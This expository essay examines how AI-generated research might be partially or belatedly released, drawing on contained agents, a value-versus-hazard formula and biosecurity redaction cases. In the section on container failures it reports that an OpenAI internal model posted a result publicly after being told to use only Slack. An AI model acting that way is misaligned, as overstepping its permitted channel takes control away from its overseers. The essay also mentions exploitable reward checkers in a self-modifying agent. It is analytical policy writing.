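# Partial and delayed release of AI-generated research

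## Contained AI agents and the choice over what to release

Partial release means publishing some of a research result and withholding the rest. Delayed release means publishing a result later than its authors could have. Researchers use both when a result is useful but dangerous, and until recently these results came from people. AI systems now produce research too, sometimes hundreds of papers at once, and someone at the company running the system has to decide what to do with each paper.

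An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again. A contained agent runs without outside network access, so it cannot search the web or send messages, and its outputs leave only after review. Its operators load what it needs beforehand and afterwards collect what it made, which may be a paper, the code behind the paper, or data. They can release each of these separately. Partnership on AI, a multi-stakeholder organisation that drew up guidance on publishing AI research, advises researchers to consider papers, data, code and trained models separately, since an insight can be safe to share when the working system built on it is not.

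Before any AI could do research, writers on AI safety proposed containing AI systems by only letting them answer questions through a single channel, mostly to stop them from acting on their own. Some of these writers noticed that the answers might also be dangerous. Containment doesn't solve that problem, because the answers are what people want to release.

### How much isolation exists

Full isolation is mostly a proposal. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for purpose-built sites with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which pass data in one direction only. The design is meant to keep foreign states from stealing or tampering with AI models, though one-way links would also suit the review of research. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND's researchers think builders could start now with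 proven technology, but they recommend detailed design and prototyping.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) is a partial exception. It runs o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on Venado, a supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from the US nuclear security laboratories share the machine. The isolation protects national security work in general, and nobody set it up to sort an AI's discoveries into safe and unsafe.

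On a small scale, *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits parts of its own supporting software. Every attempt runs in a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment, with the network off by default. The agent cannot publish. If a change it makes to itself raises its score by a suspiciously large amount, the system holds the change for review instead of activating it. The developers saw no attempt to escape, but two of the checking programs that the operator had written were exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them.

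The nearest real cases of contained agents doing important research come from AI companies testing unreleased models. The best documented case dates from April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a model it had not released to the public to search open-source software for security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet or other systems, then gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported that there was no bug or produced a bug report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file. The model was isolated while it made these findings, but by a software container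 rather than a separate building like RAND's.

Such containers can fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to report a result only on the company's Slack but posted it on a public site instead. Outsiders saw the result before OpenAI closed the posting, and they later built record-setting work on it.

### Who reviews the output

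Anthropic first had another copy of the model check whether the flaw in each bug report was real and worth pursuing. Professional human triagers then checked the most severe reports before Anthropic told the software's maintainers. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the model's reports are accurate, but it is not evidence about whether they are safe to publish.

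OpenAI used a different process to select the AI-written mathematics it released in October 2026. The company posed roughly 4,000 problems to a model that was unreleased, though not necessarily isolated, and itself chose the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough to publish. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, but the panel did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

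Reviewers can disagree badly about how dangerous a piece of research is. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, discussed the review of a report on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. People wrote that report after testing the screening with AI design tools. Diggans found that reviewers' opinions ranged widely and followed each person's tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had outsized influence, because text can be cut until everyone is satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, said his company asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks over imagined ones, and they agreed without much trouble. The two reviews dealt with different material, so the comparison is loose,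 but the question reviewers are asked probably accounts for some of the spread in their answers.

Reviewers also have interests of their own. Partnership on AI lists pressures towards openness, such as the need to publish and the advantage of being first, and pressures towards secrecy, such as fear of blame and the commercial value of a secret. A company that reviews its own model's output faces all of these at once. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it withheld a result for safety or to protect a trade secret.

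### Information hazards and dual use

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. For example, if a botanist publishes the exact location of a rare orchid, collectors may dig it up. Something is dual-use if people can use it for both protection and harm. A council could use a map of a town's unlit streets to decide where to put lamps, and a thief could use it to choose where to steal.

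"Information hazard" refers only to the danger of a piece of information, while "dual-use" adds that someone needs the same information to protect something. The hard choices concern outputs that are both dangerous and useful. A report of a software flaw is a clear example, because the details that show a maintainer what to repair also show an attacker what to exploit. A reviewer can leave a dangerous result in the container if it is of no use to anyone, and should release a useful, harmless one in full. Partnership on AI expects openness to be the responsible course for most research.

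### What suppression costs

Full release means publishing the complete output, including methods, data and code. Withholding means releasing nothing, not even the fact that the result exists. Withholding is sometimes right. Partnership on AI points out that in some cases even the news that a new capability is possible could be dangerous. A reviewer who withholds a result can also still publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. But withholding has drawbacks, which largely affect people who never learn that anything was withheld.

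The most obvious drawback of withholding a report of a software flaw is that the flaw stays unfixed. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, contained a flaw for 27 years that allowed a remote attacker to crash machines running it. Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 altogether, and OpenBSD's users now have a patch. If Anthropic had kept the report to itself, the flaw would have remained open to independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same result without access to the withheld output. Carlini and colleagues expect models with similar abilities to become broadly available. They also show that repair is slow even when the finder wants to disclose. At the time of writing, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, partly because human checking takes so long.

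A safety method can go unused in the same way. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce deception and other alignment failures, in which AI systems don't behave as people intend. Their best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The experiment offers evidence about what such agents can contribute, but it did not test containment. If a reviewer had withheld the method for fear that it also teaches something about producing deception, other developers would have had to rediscover it or do without.

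Withholding results can also leave errors unnoticed. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems from the First Proof challenge and posted all ten attempts. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that staff first thought the attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but changed their minds within a week, after commentary from the organisers and analysis by other mathematicians. If OpenAI had kept the proofs private, it might still count that attempt as a success. OpenAI does not mention isolating the model in this case, and its researchers guided some of the attempts.

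Errors also surfaced after the October release. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a round-up of news about flawed papers, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within about a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Because the company announced the error itself, the episode is weaker evidence than First Proof that outsiders catch what insiders miss, but it does show that a single mistake can spread to work that depends on it.

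How much checking is lost when release is limited depends on the field. Some of the October proofs have versions in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and a proof that passes this check does not need many readers to confirm it. Many software flaws are nearly as easy to confirm. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, all 112 were real. Results in biology are much harder to check. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that researchers cannot make a suspect protein in the laboratory to see whether it would be an excellent weapon, so it is hard to know when a result is a threat. Too much caution can then delay work on countermeasures, meaning anything that removes or reduces the danger, such as a treatment, a screening update or a software patch.

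### Four options in between

A reviewer who wants neither full release nor withholding has four other options.

- **Redaction** is publishing a document after removing chosen passages, data or code.
- **An abstracted summary** is a new, shorter text that states what the agent found but not how to do it.
- **An embargo** is a delay before publication that ends on a date or with an event, such as the arrival of a countermeasure.
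- **Vetted access** is giving the full output only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

Redaction removes parts of the document, a summary replaces it, an embargo delays its release, and vetted access limits who can read it. These options differ in how much of the benefit of full release they keep and how much of the danger remains.

A heavily redacted paper can be as short as a summary, but the remaining text is original and may help a reader with reconstruction, which means working out the withheld detail from what was released. Whoever writes a summary starts from scratch and chooses what to include. A delay with no end date and no event to end it is withholding. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) points to a growing practice among AI companies of restricting access to models. Vetted access to a finding is different, because people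 with access to a model can use it to make further findings.

In a hypothetical case, a contained agent examines a free program for opening compressed files, used on hundreds of millions of computers, and finds that a specially made file lets a stranger take over the machine. Its report names the program, identifies the faulty lines, includes a working demonstration and proposes a repair. Under redaction, the reviewer publishes the report without the faulty lines and the demonstration. With an abstracted summary, the reviewer publishes only a new paragraph warning that the program has a serious flaw and that people should not open compressed files from strangers. Under an embargo, the reviewer publishes the whole report once the repaired version of the program is out. With vetted access, the reviewer sends the complete report only to the program's maintainers and a few security teams, after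 checking who they are and why they want it.

Each of these options is incomplete on its own. A summary warns users but gives the maintainers very little information for a repair. An embargo delays release until there is a repair, but somebody has to see the report to write one. So reviewers combine the options, as Partnership on AI expects them to in most cases. Anthropic did so with a flaw that its model found in a virtual machine monitor, a program that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart. Under the company's procedure, the maintainers get the report privately. The public got a general description that left out the project's name. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the underlying document once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw. Until then, they provided a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the secret text that will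 let readers confirm later that the text already existed.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publishes the details later. This works because software usually has a maintainer, but many AI findings have no one in that role. Partnership on AI gives the example of a technique for making realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can patch. A reviewer could look for researchers who work on detecting such video, but anyone can claim to be one, and finding the right people may require announcing that the technique exists.

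## How to weigh a partial release

To choose among these options, a reviewer has to compare the good each one does with the harm it lets through. A short formula helps. Let V be the value of full release and H its hazard, meaning the harm the reviewer expects publication to add. A partial release delivers a share r of that value (the recovered value) and lets through a share q of the hazard (the residual hazard). It is therefore worth:

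rV − qH

Withholding is worth zero because nothing gets out. Full release is worth V − H because r and q are both 1. The formula requires value and harm to be in the same unit, which is difficult because there is no obvious way to weigh patched computers against successful attacks. The formula is still useful for seeing which estimates a decision depends on.

### An example with invented numbers

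Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an output has value V = 100 and hazard H = 300. Full release is worth 100 − 300 = −200, so the reviewer shouldn't publish everything. A redacted version that keeps 40% of the value and 20% of the hazard is worth 40 − 60 = −20, which is still worse than publishing nothing. A summary that keeps 25% of the value and 5% of the hazard is worth 25 − 15 = +10. Vetted access does best, at +30.

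| Option | r | q | Worth if H = 300 | Worth if H = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | 1 | −200 | −50 |
| Redaction | 0.4 | 0.2 | −20 | +10 |
| Abstracted summary | 0.25 | 0.05 | +10 | +17.5 |
| Vetted access | 0.6 | 0.1 | +30 | +45 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An embargo has no row because its r and q depend on how long it lasts and whether a fix arrives before it ends.

A release option is better than withholding when r/q is greater than H/V. In the example, H is three times V, so r/q must be greater than 3. Redaction has a ratio of 2, so it is worse than withholding. The summary is better than withholding because its ratio is 5, even though it gives readers less information than the redacted version.

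Now suppose there is a 0.5 probability that attackers already hold the result. Publication adds harm only if they don't, so H halves to 150. Redaction rises to +10, but full release is still at −50. With these numbers, the common argument that "they probably have it already" justifies publishing a redacted version but not the full one. Full release beats vetted access only if H falls below about 44, which requires a probability of about 85% that attackers have the result. That probability grows over time as other people rediscover the result. V is still 100 here, which may be too low, since a warning is more urgent if somebody is already using the attack.

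The estimate of q matters just as much. Suppose an AI model can work out most of what the reviewer removed, so that redaction's q is really 0.6. With H at 150, redaction is worth 40 − 90 = −50. That is as bad as full release, but defenders get less than half the information.

Something like this happened in autumn 2026 with a harmless mathematical result. OpenAI's models had produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The committee of physicists deciding how to release it published the proof's Lean code but withheld the 1,147-page explanation. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post very critical of OpenAI. Lean code contains every logical step of a proof, so this was much easier than filling real gaps would be, and a reviewer who removes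 only the explanation withholds little.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

A reviewer using the formula still has to estimate V and H. The most useful guide is probably *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), on when publishing research leads to more misuse and when to less. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about human researchers, but their argument doesn't depend on who made the discovery. Their framework covers only security, so it helps with H and the protective part of V, but not with the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. It also concentrates on deliberate attacks, although they suggest extending it to accidents, such as an outbreak from a laboratory with poor safety standards.

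How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers, and on whether they could use it. Some publications contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment and years of training. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

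Different parts of a publication help different attackers. Code helps weaker attackers most, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. A highly original idea helps strong groups that would not have thought of it themselves. A reviewer who cuts the code but leaves the idea therefore protects people from amateurs but not from a well-funded team. The single q in the formula averages over attackers of very different ability.

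The 0.5 in the example is also an average across attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against arguing that publication is harmless because the most capable attacker, usually a state, already knows the information, since many other attackers don't. They also reject the common argument that the hazard can be discounted because another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

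That last rule is easier to accept where a field has shared norms. If a competitor really will publish next week regardless, a company that withholds its own version gives up the value of releasing it and prevents almost none of the harm. But reviewers are bad judges of what competitors will do, and they have a motive to believe that publication is inevitable.

Under the framework, the value of a release to defenders also depends on whether they already know about the weakness and whether they can use what they learn. A warning helps a lot when the weakness is one of many hidden in a system, but little when the technology has only one obvious misuse and everybody has thought of it. To use the warning, someone has to be able to fix the weakness, which depends on whether it is superficial or part of how the system works. The fix then has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can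 change its code once for all its users, whereas a fault in a door lock needs a locksmith at every door.

### Software and other fields

Software does well on nearly all of these points. In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them on their own. These reasons make a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it.

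The other examples, all human discoveries, look much worse. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no HIV vaccine, so research on making such a virus would help an attacker far more than a doctor. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who came from computer security, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy other than giving up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, although publishing such a finding was normal in computer security.

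Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI to resemble the locks more than software. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no one can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that the delay was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before disclosing a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that the month makes sense for software because a patch arrives by the end of it, whereas convincing fake text has no patch.

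The software half of the contrast has weakened. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and repair has not kept up, as the slow patching of the flaws found by Anthropic's contained model illustrates. This has two opposite effects on the formula. Attackers with similar models are more likely to have found a given flaw already, which lowers the hazard that publication adds. But each flaw also stays open longer, so publishing it can do damage for longer. The advice to publish after the patch still holds, but the assumption that the patch will arrive within a few weeks looks much shakier than it did in 2020.

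Shevlane and Dafoe accept that research on a disease could favour publication if someone can develop a treatment reasonably soon. So the case for publication depends on whether people can fix a weakness quickly, which varies within most fields. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security "in a significant fraction of cases", based on reasoning and examples rather than a count of cases.

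### Separating useful detail from dangerous detail

A partial release makes sense only if the useful part of a result can be separated from the dangerous part. If each useful detail is also a dangerous one, r and q in the formula are always equal, and any partial release is worth r(V − H). When H is larger than V, that value is negative for every r above zero, so the reviewer should withhold everything. When V is larger, the value is highest at r = 1, so the reviewer should publish everything.

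The premise holds fairly well for nuclear weapons. People planning shelters need to know how large the explosion is and how far fallout spreads, but not how to enrich uranium. As Shevlane and Dafoe remark, a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. A government could therefore publish the effects of the bomb and keep the centrifuge design secret with almost no loss to planners. But the published information wouldn't help them much, because no shelter gives adequate protection against a nuclear attack. Separating the two kinds of information can keep q low, but it doesn't make the published part more useful.

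Redaction fails for systems that detect fakes, because the harmful part can't be separated from the useful part. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes false news articles, to study how to catch them. They then ran Grover's articles through a detector and kept the ones that passed. Those articles were harder to detect, unless the researchers trained the detector on many of them. Anyone with the detector can do the same filtering, so the detector a newspaper needs to catch fakes also lets a propagandist choose which fakes to send out.

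The remaining option in such a case is to restrict who gets the detector, giving it to newspapers but not to the public. Vetted access works this way, while an embargo restricts release until a fix is in place. Both can work only if the dangerous use can be separated from the useful one, either by reader or by time.

Master keys fall in between. A landlord could act on a warning that the locks are unsafe, even without proof, but replacing them is expensive, so the landlord might reasonably want proof first.

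### Outside checking as part of the value

Some of V comes from strangers finding mistakes. An unsound result is worth little to defenders, and an unsound repair may be worse than none if people rely on it. Pure mathematics is useful for studying this because it has few uses for an attacker outside cryptography, so nearly everything at stake is value.

The largest example is OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three that OpenAI withdrew a day later came from the large group of papers without Lean proofs. In November 2026 the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, said about 45% of the papers had machine-checkable proof code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure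 of about 42% from OpenAI's repository, for the main results only.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error behind the withdrawals. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. If so, the company could have found the error while keeping all 722 papers private, which matters for the size of V.

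Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard went through 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. That partial release would have served to direct readers' attention to the results most likely to be right, rather than to prevent any danger.

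The October release was not quite complete either. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not give the computing time for individual problems or say which prompts it had used, although its advisory group had recommended publishing such details. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that people should treat claims about solving problems in a single attempt as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results. It is hard to see what danger publishing the computing times could pose. Leaving them out lowers r in the formula without changing q.

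People can check a formal proof without understanding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Outsiders could confirm that the proof was correct even though nobody could read the argument. A release can therefore be almost fully checkable while explaining very little.

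But the checker confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the code. Even for that, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks authors to show that the whole project compiles, that the main theorem is part of what compiles, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The checker does not confirm that the statement matches what the authors have claimed publicly. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains.

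The Yang–Mills proof had a similar problem. While only the committee could see it, outsiders had to guess what OpenAI meant by proving that the theory "exists", and *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, consists mostly of such guesses. After the Lean code was released, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that OpenAI had proved a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. The committee could judge whether the proof was correct without outside help, but outsiders could compare the theorem with the press release only after publication.

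Outside readers also catch problems that proof checkers don't detect. Mathematicians who read an earlier OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages found that two of its most exciting results used existing ideas that the paper didn't properly cite, according to Scientific American.

A reviewer can include all this in the formula by assigning part of V to outside checking. Suppose, again with an invented number, that 30 of the 100 points come from outsiders finding errors. A summary that omits the argument gives them nothing to check, so its r can't exceed 0.7, however well written it is. Vetted access keeps some of the 30 points, depending on how many people get access and whether they are free to say publicly that the result is wrong.

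### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single figure for the hazard, but real reviewers don't have one. Suppose H = 300 is the average of a 90% chance that the output is nearly harmless (H = 50) and a 10% chance that it is disastrous (H = 2,550). The expected worth of vetted access is still +30, but it is worth +55 in the good case and −195 in the bad case. In the bad case, the summary would lose about 103 and withholding would lose nothing. A reviewer who cares mainly about avoiding disaster might choose the summary or withholding, even though vetted access has the best average. The formula doesn't show whether that choice is wise or mistaken.

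The calculation also treats every decision as final. Withholding can be reversed, so waiting has a value that the zero for withholding leaves out. Suppose a month of testing would reveal which of the two hazards is the real one. The reviewer would then grant vetted access and gain 55 if H is 50, or withhold and gain nothing if H is 2,550. Weighted by probability, the average gain is 49.5, compared with 30 for granting access now, so waiting is better as long as the delay itself loses less than 19.5. The loss is probably smaller than that for a mathematical proof, but it might not be for a software flaw that attackers are close to finding.

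Redaction has a similar problem, because q can rise after publication. A redacted paper that was worth +10 when it appeared falls to −50 once a better model can fill the gaps, and by then the reviewer can do nothing about it. OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public when it corrects one of its October manuscripts, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. That is good practice for mathematics, where readers want to see what changed. Deleting the old version of a dangerous document would hardly help, since other people would already have copies.

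Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses as though they fell on the same people. People in computer security have traditionally argued that disclosure lets users decide for themselves what to do. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that disclosure doesn't empower users who have no good solution to choose. The redacted report was worth +10, a gain of 40 less a harm of 30. The gain might go to large companies whose security teams can act on a partial description the same afternoon, and the harm might fall on small clinics that install updates twice a year. The company that publishes the report gets the credit for finding the flaw and may bear none of the harm.

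## Redacting the dangerous detail

Journal editors often cut passages from papers, usually to improve them, but redaction for safety removes data that readers would normally need. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) draws this distinction and explains why scientists object to safety redaction. Without the data, other scientists cannot repeat a study or check that the evidence supports its conclusion. Many scientists also believe in openness on principle, partly because a fact with no obvious use today may prove useful later.

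How much a redaction hinders a defender depends on what the reviewer removes. Suppose an agent discovers that adding a faint noise to a recording fools a bank's telephone voice check. If the reviewer removes the parameters (the exact pitch and loudness), the bank knows it has a problem but has to search for the noise itself before it can test a repair. A thief has to do the same search. Removing the code hinders the bank less, since good engineers can rewrite a program from a description. But if their version fails, they won't know whether they made the mistake or the agent did. Removing the dataset of doctored recordings probably hinders the bank more, because it would have used them to train a better voice check.

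The agent's log also records failed attempts, including repairs that didn't work. People rarely publish failures, so a reviewer may cut them without seeing that as a loss. The bank could then waste weeks on a repair that the agent had already ruled out. But a thief who read the log would learn that any bank using that repair is still vulnerable.

In biology, the removed part is often a genetic sequence. Laboratories use sequences to build tests that detect an organism or toxin in a patient, and to judge how closely it resembles something they can already treat. The two best-documented redactions in biology involved genetic detail, and scientists made the underlying discoveries without AI.

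### Bird flu, 2011–12

In 2011 two teams independently altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people or spreads between them, but about 60% of people known to have caught it had died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his team's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*.

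The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's non-binding advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an article in which the board's members explained their unanimous recommendation and called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

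The conclusion was valuable even without the methods. Scientists hadn't known whether H5N1 could ever adapt to spread between mammals, and a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines needs that answer more than a list of mutations. But the list, which is what an attacker would want, could also help laboratories that monitor the virus in birds recognise a dangerous strain early.

The government therefore planned to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the journals' editors would consider redacted papers only if flu researchers and the laboratories tracking the virus had some way to get the omitted details.

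No such route existed. John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that he and his collaborators told the board this, to no effect. Paul Keim, a board member, said that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job".

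The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 participants to Geneva on 16–17 February 2012 to discuss the problem. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They saw no quick way to settle who would decide which laboratories qualified to receive the redacted details, how to send those details safely, or how to keep them secret among so many people in so many countries. Some also doubted that redaction would hide much, because both teams had used standard methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the results. It preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

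Export controls made selective sharing harder still. They restrict sending weapons-related information abroad but normally exempt basic research that scientists share freely. CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), from an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, explains that when both authors agreed to redact, they were no longer sharing everything, so the exemption lapsed and the controls took effect. Redaction therefore created a legal obstacle to giving the removed details to foreign laboratories that needed them.

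### Why the board changed its advice

The board met again on 29–30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought neither paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also thought knowing the mutations could help with monitoring the virus, and that other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding health information.

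The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and they doubted its benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract people from more important ones. Existing monitoring was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. In terms of the formula, the dissenters estimated the hazard as higher and the value as lower, so more evidence about either could have changed votes.

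*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, as Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Controversial bird flu study published* (2012) reports. Fouchier also had to wait for the Dutch government, which required an export licence. Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public* dates the full publication of his paper in *Science* to 21 June. The board had still wanted Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

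Two things had changed between the votes, and either could have changed a member's mind. The board had learned that there was still no way to share the details selectively, which made a redacted paper less useful. It had also received new information about the danger, including clarification that ferrets did not die when they caught Fouchier's virus through the air. The change in the vote therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the board tried redaction and found that it didn't work.

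Michael Imperiale, who sat on the board, said in April 2012 that the lack of a sharing route was a major factor in the board's reversal and had left an all-or-nothing choice. At the National Academies workshop in 2025, he instead said that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not heeded the original advice. That is hard to reconcile with the 2012 record, which shows that the government adopted the advice, both authors agreed to redact and the board then reversed its position. His earlier account is probably more reliable, and it suggests that the board gave up on redaction largely because nobody had built the sharing system that was supposed to go with it.

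### The botulinum toxin, 2013–15

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in over 40 years. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found it in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and the team reported that existing antitoxins did not work against this one. The journal let them leave out the genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment.

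Opinions differed on whether a redacted paper was worth publishing. One of the journal's reviewers thought the papers had little value for medicine or biodefence without the sequence, and suggested waiting a year or two until there was a countermeasure, then publishing everything. Fouchier also asked why the team couldn't wait. The deputy editor, David Hooper, told the reporter Helen Branswell that the journal had felt it was important to let other scientists know.

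Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision as a precedent. They also asked how responsible scientists would get the data, and who would count as responsible. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) shows that access was already a serious problem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011, to find out whether the national antitoxin stockpile would work. Officials from several agencies repeated the request at a meeting in May 2012. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

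Other specialists couldn't get the strain or the sequence either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients. He also suspected that the toxin was just a hybrid of known types, but he couldn't check. The journal's editors had expected the team to share with reputable scientists but had not made sure they would. The redaction was Arnon's idea. A later notice in the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, confirmed that the federal government had not recommended withholding the sequence.

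Within a year of getting the strain, the CDC found that the existing antitoxin worked. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that the toxin was indeed a hybrid, and that the part the immune system recognises closely resembles a known type. *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* (Maslanka, Luquez and colleagues, 2015) describes the tests in mice and nerve cells, in which existing antitoxins completely blocked the toxin's effects. Susan Maslanka of the CDC guessed that the California team had used an older, weaker antitoxin.

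Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration released the sequence in December 2014, six months before those results appeared. CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought* explains that the FDA scientists already knew of the CDC's early findings. The sequence stayed secret until there was a treatment, as planned, but the treatment had been in the national stockpile all along.

Redacting the sequence was a serious mistake because it was part of the evidence that the toxin was less dangerous than the team believed. An independent laboratory that compared the sequence with known toxins would have had good reason to test the existing antitoxin again. A reviewer who redacts a result because it seems dangerous may also remove the evidence others need to show that the danger is not real.

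Redaction caused only part of the delay. The CDC needed the bacteria more than the withheld sequence, and Arnon could have supplied the bacteria while keeping the sequence out of the journal. Keim thought the journal's solution worked because it warned people without helping attackers. But he also thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner and been given the sequence in confidence. He suggested that an independent third party could handle such data, or that secrecy could have an expiry date.

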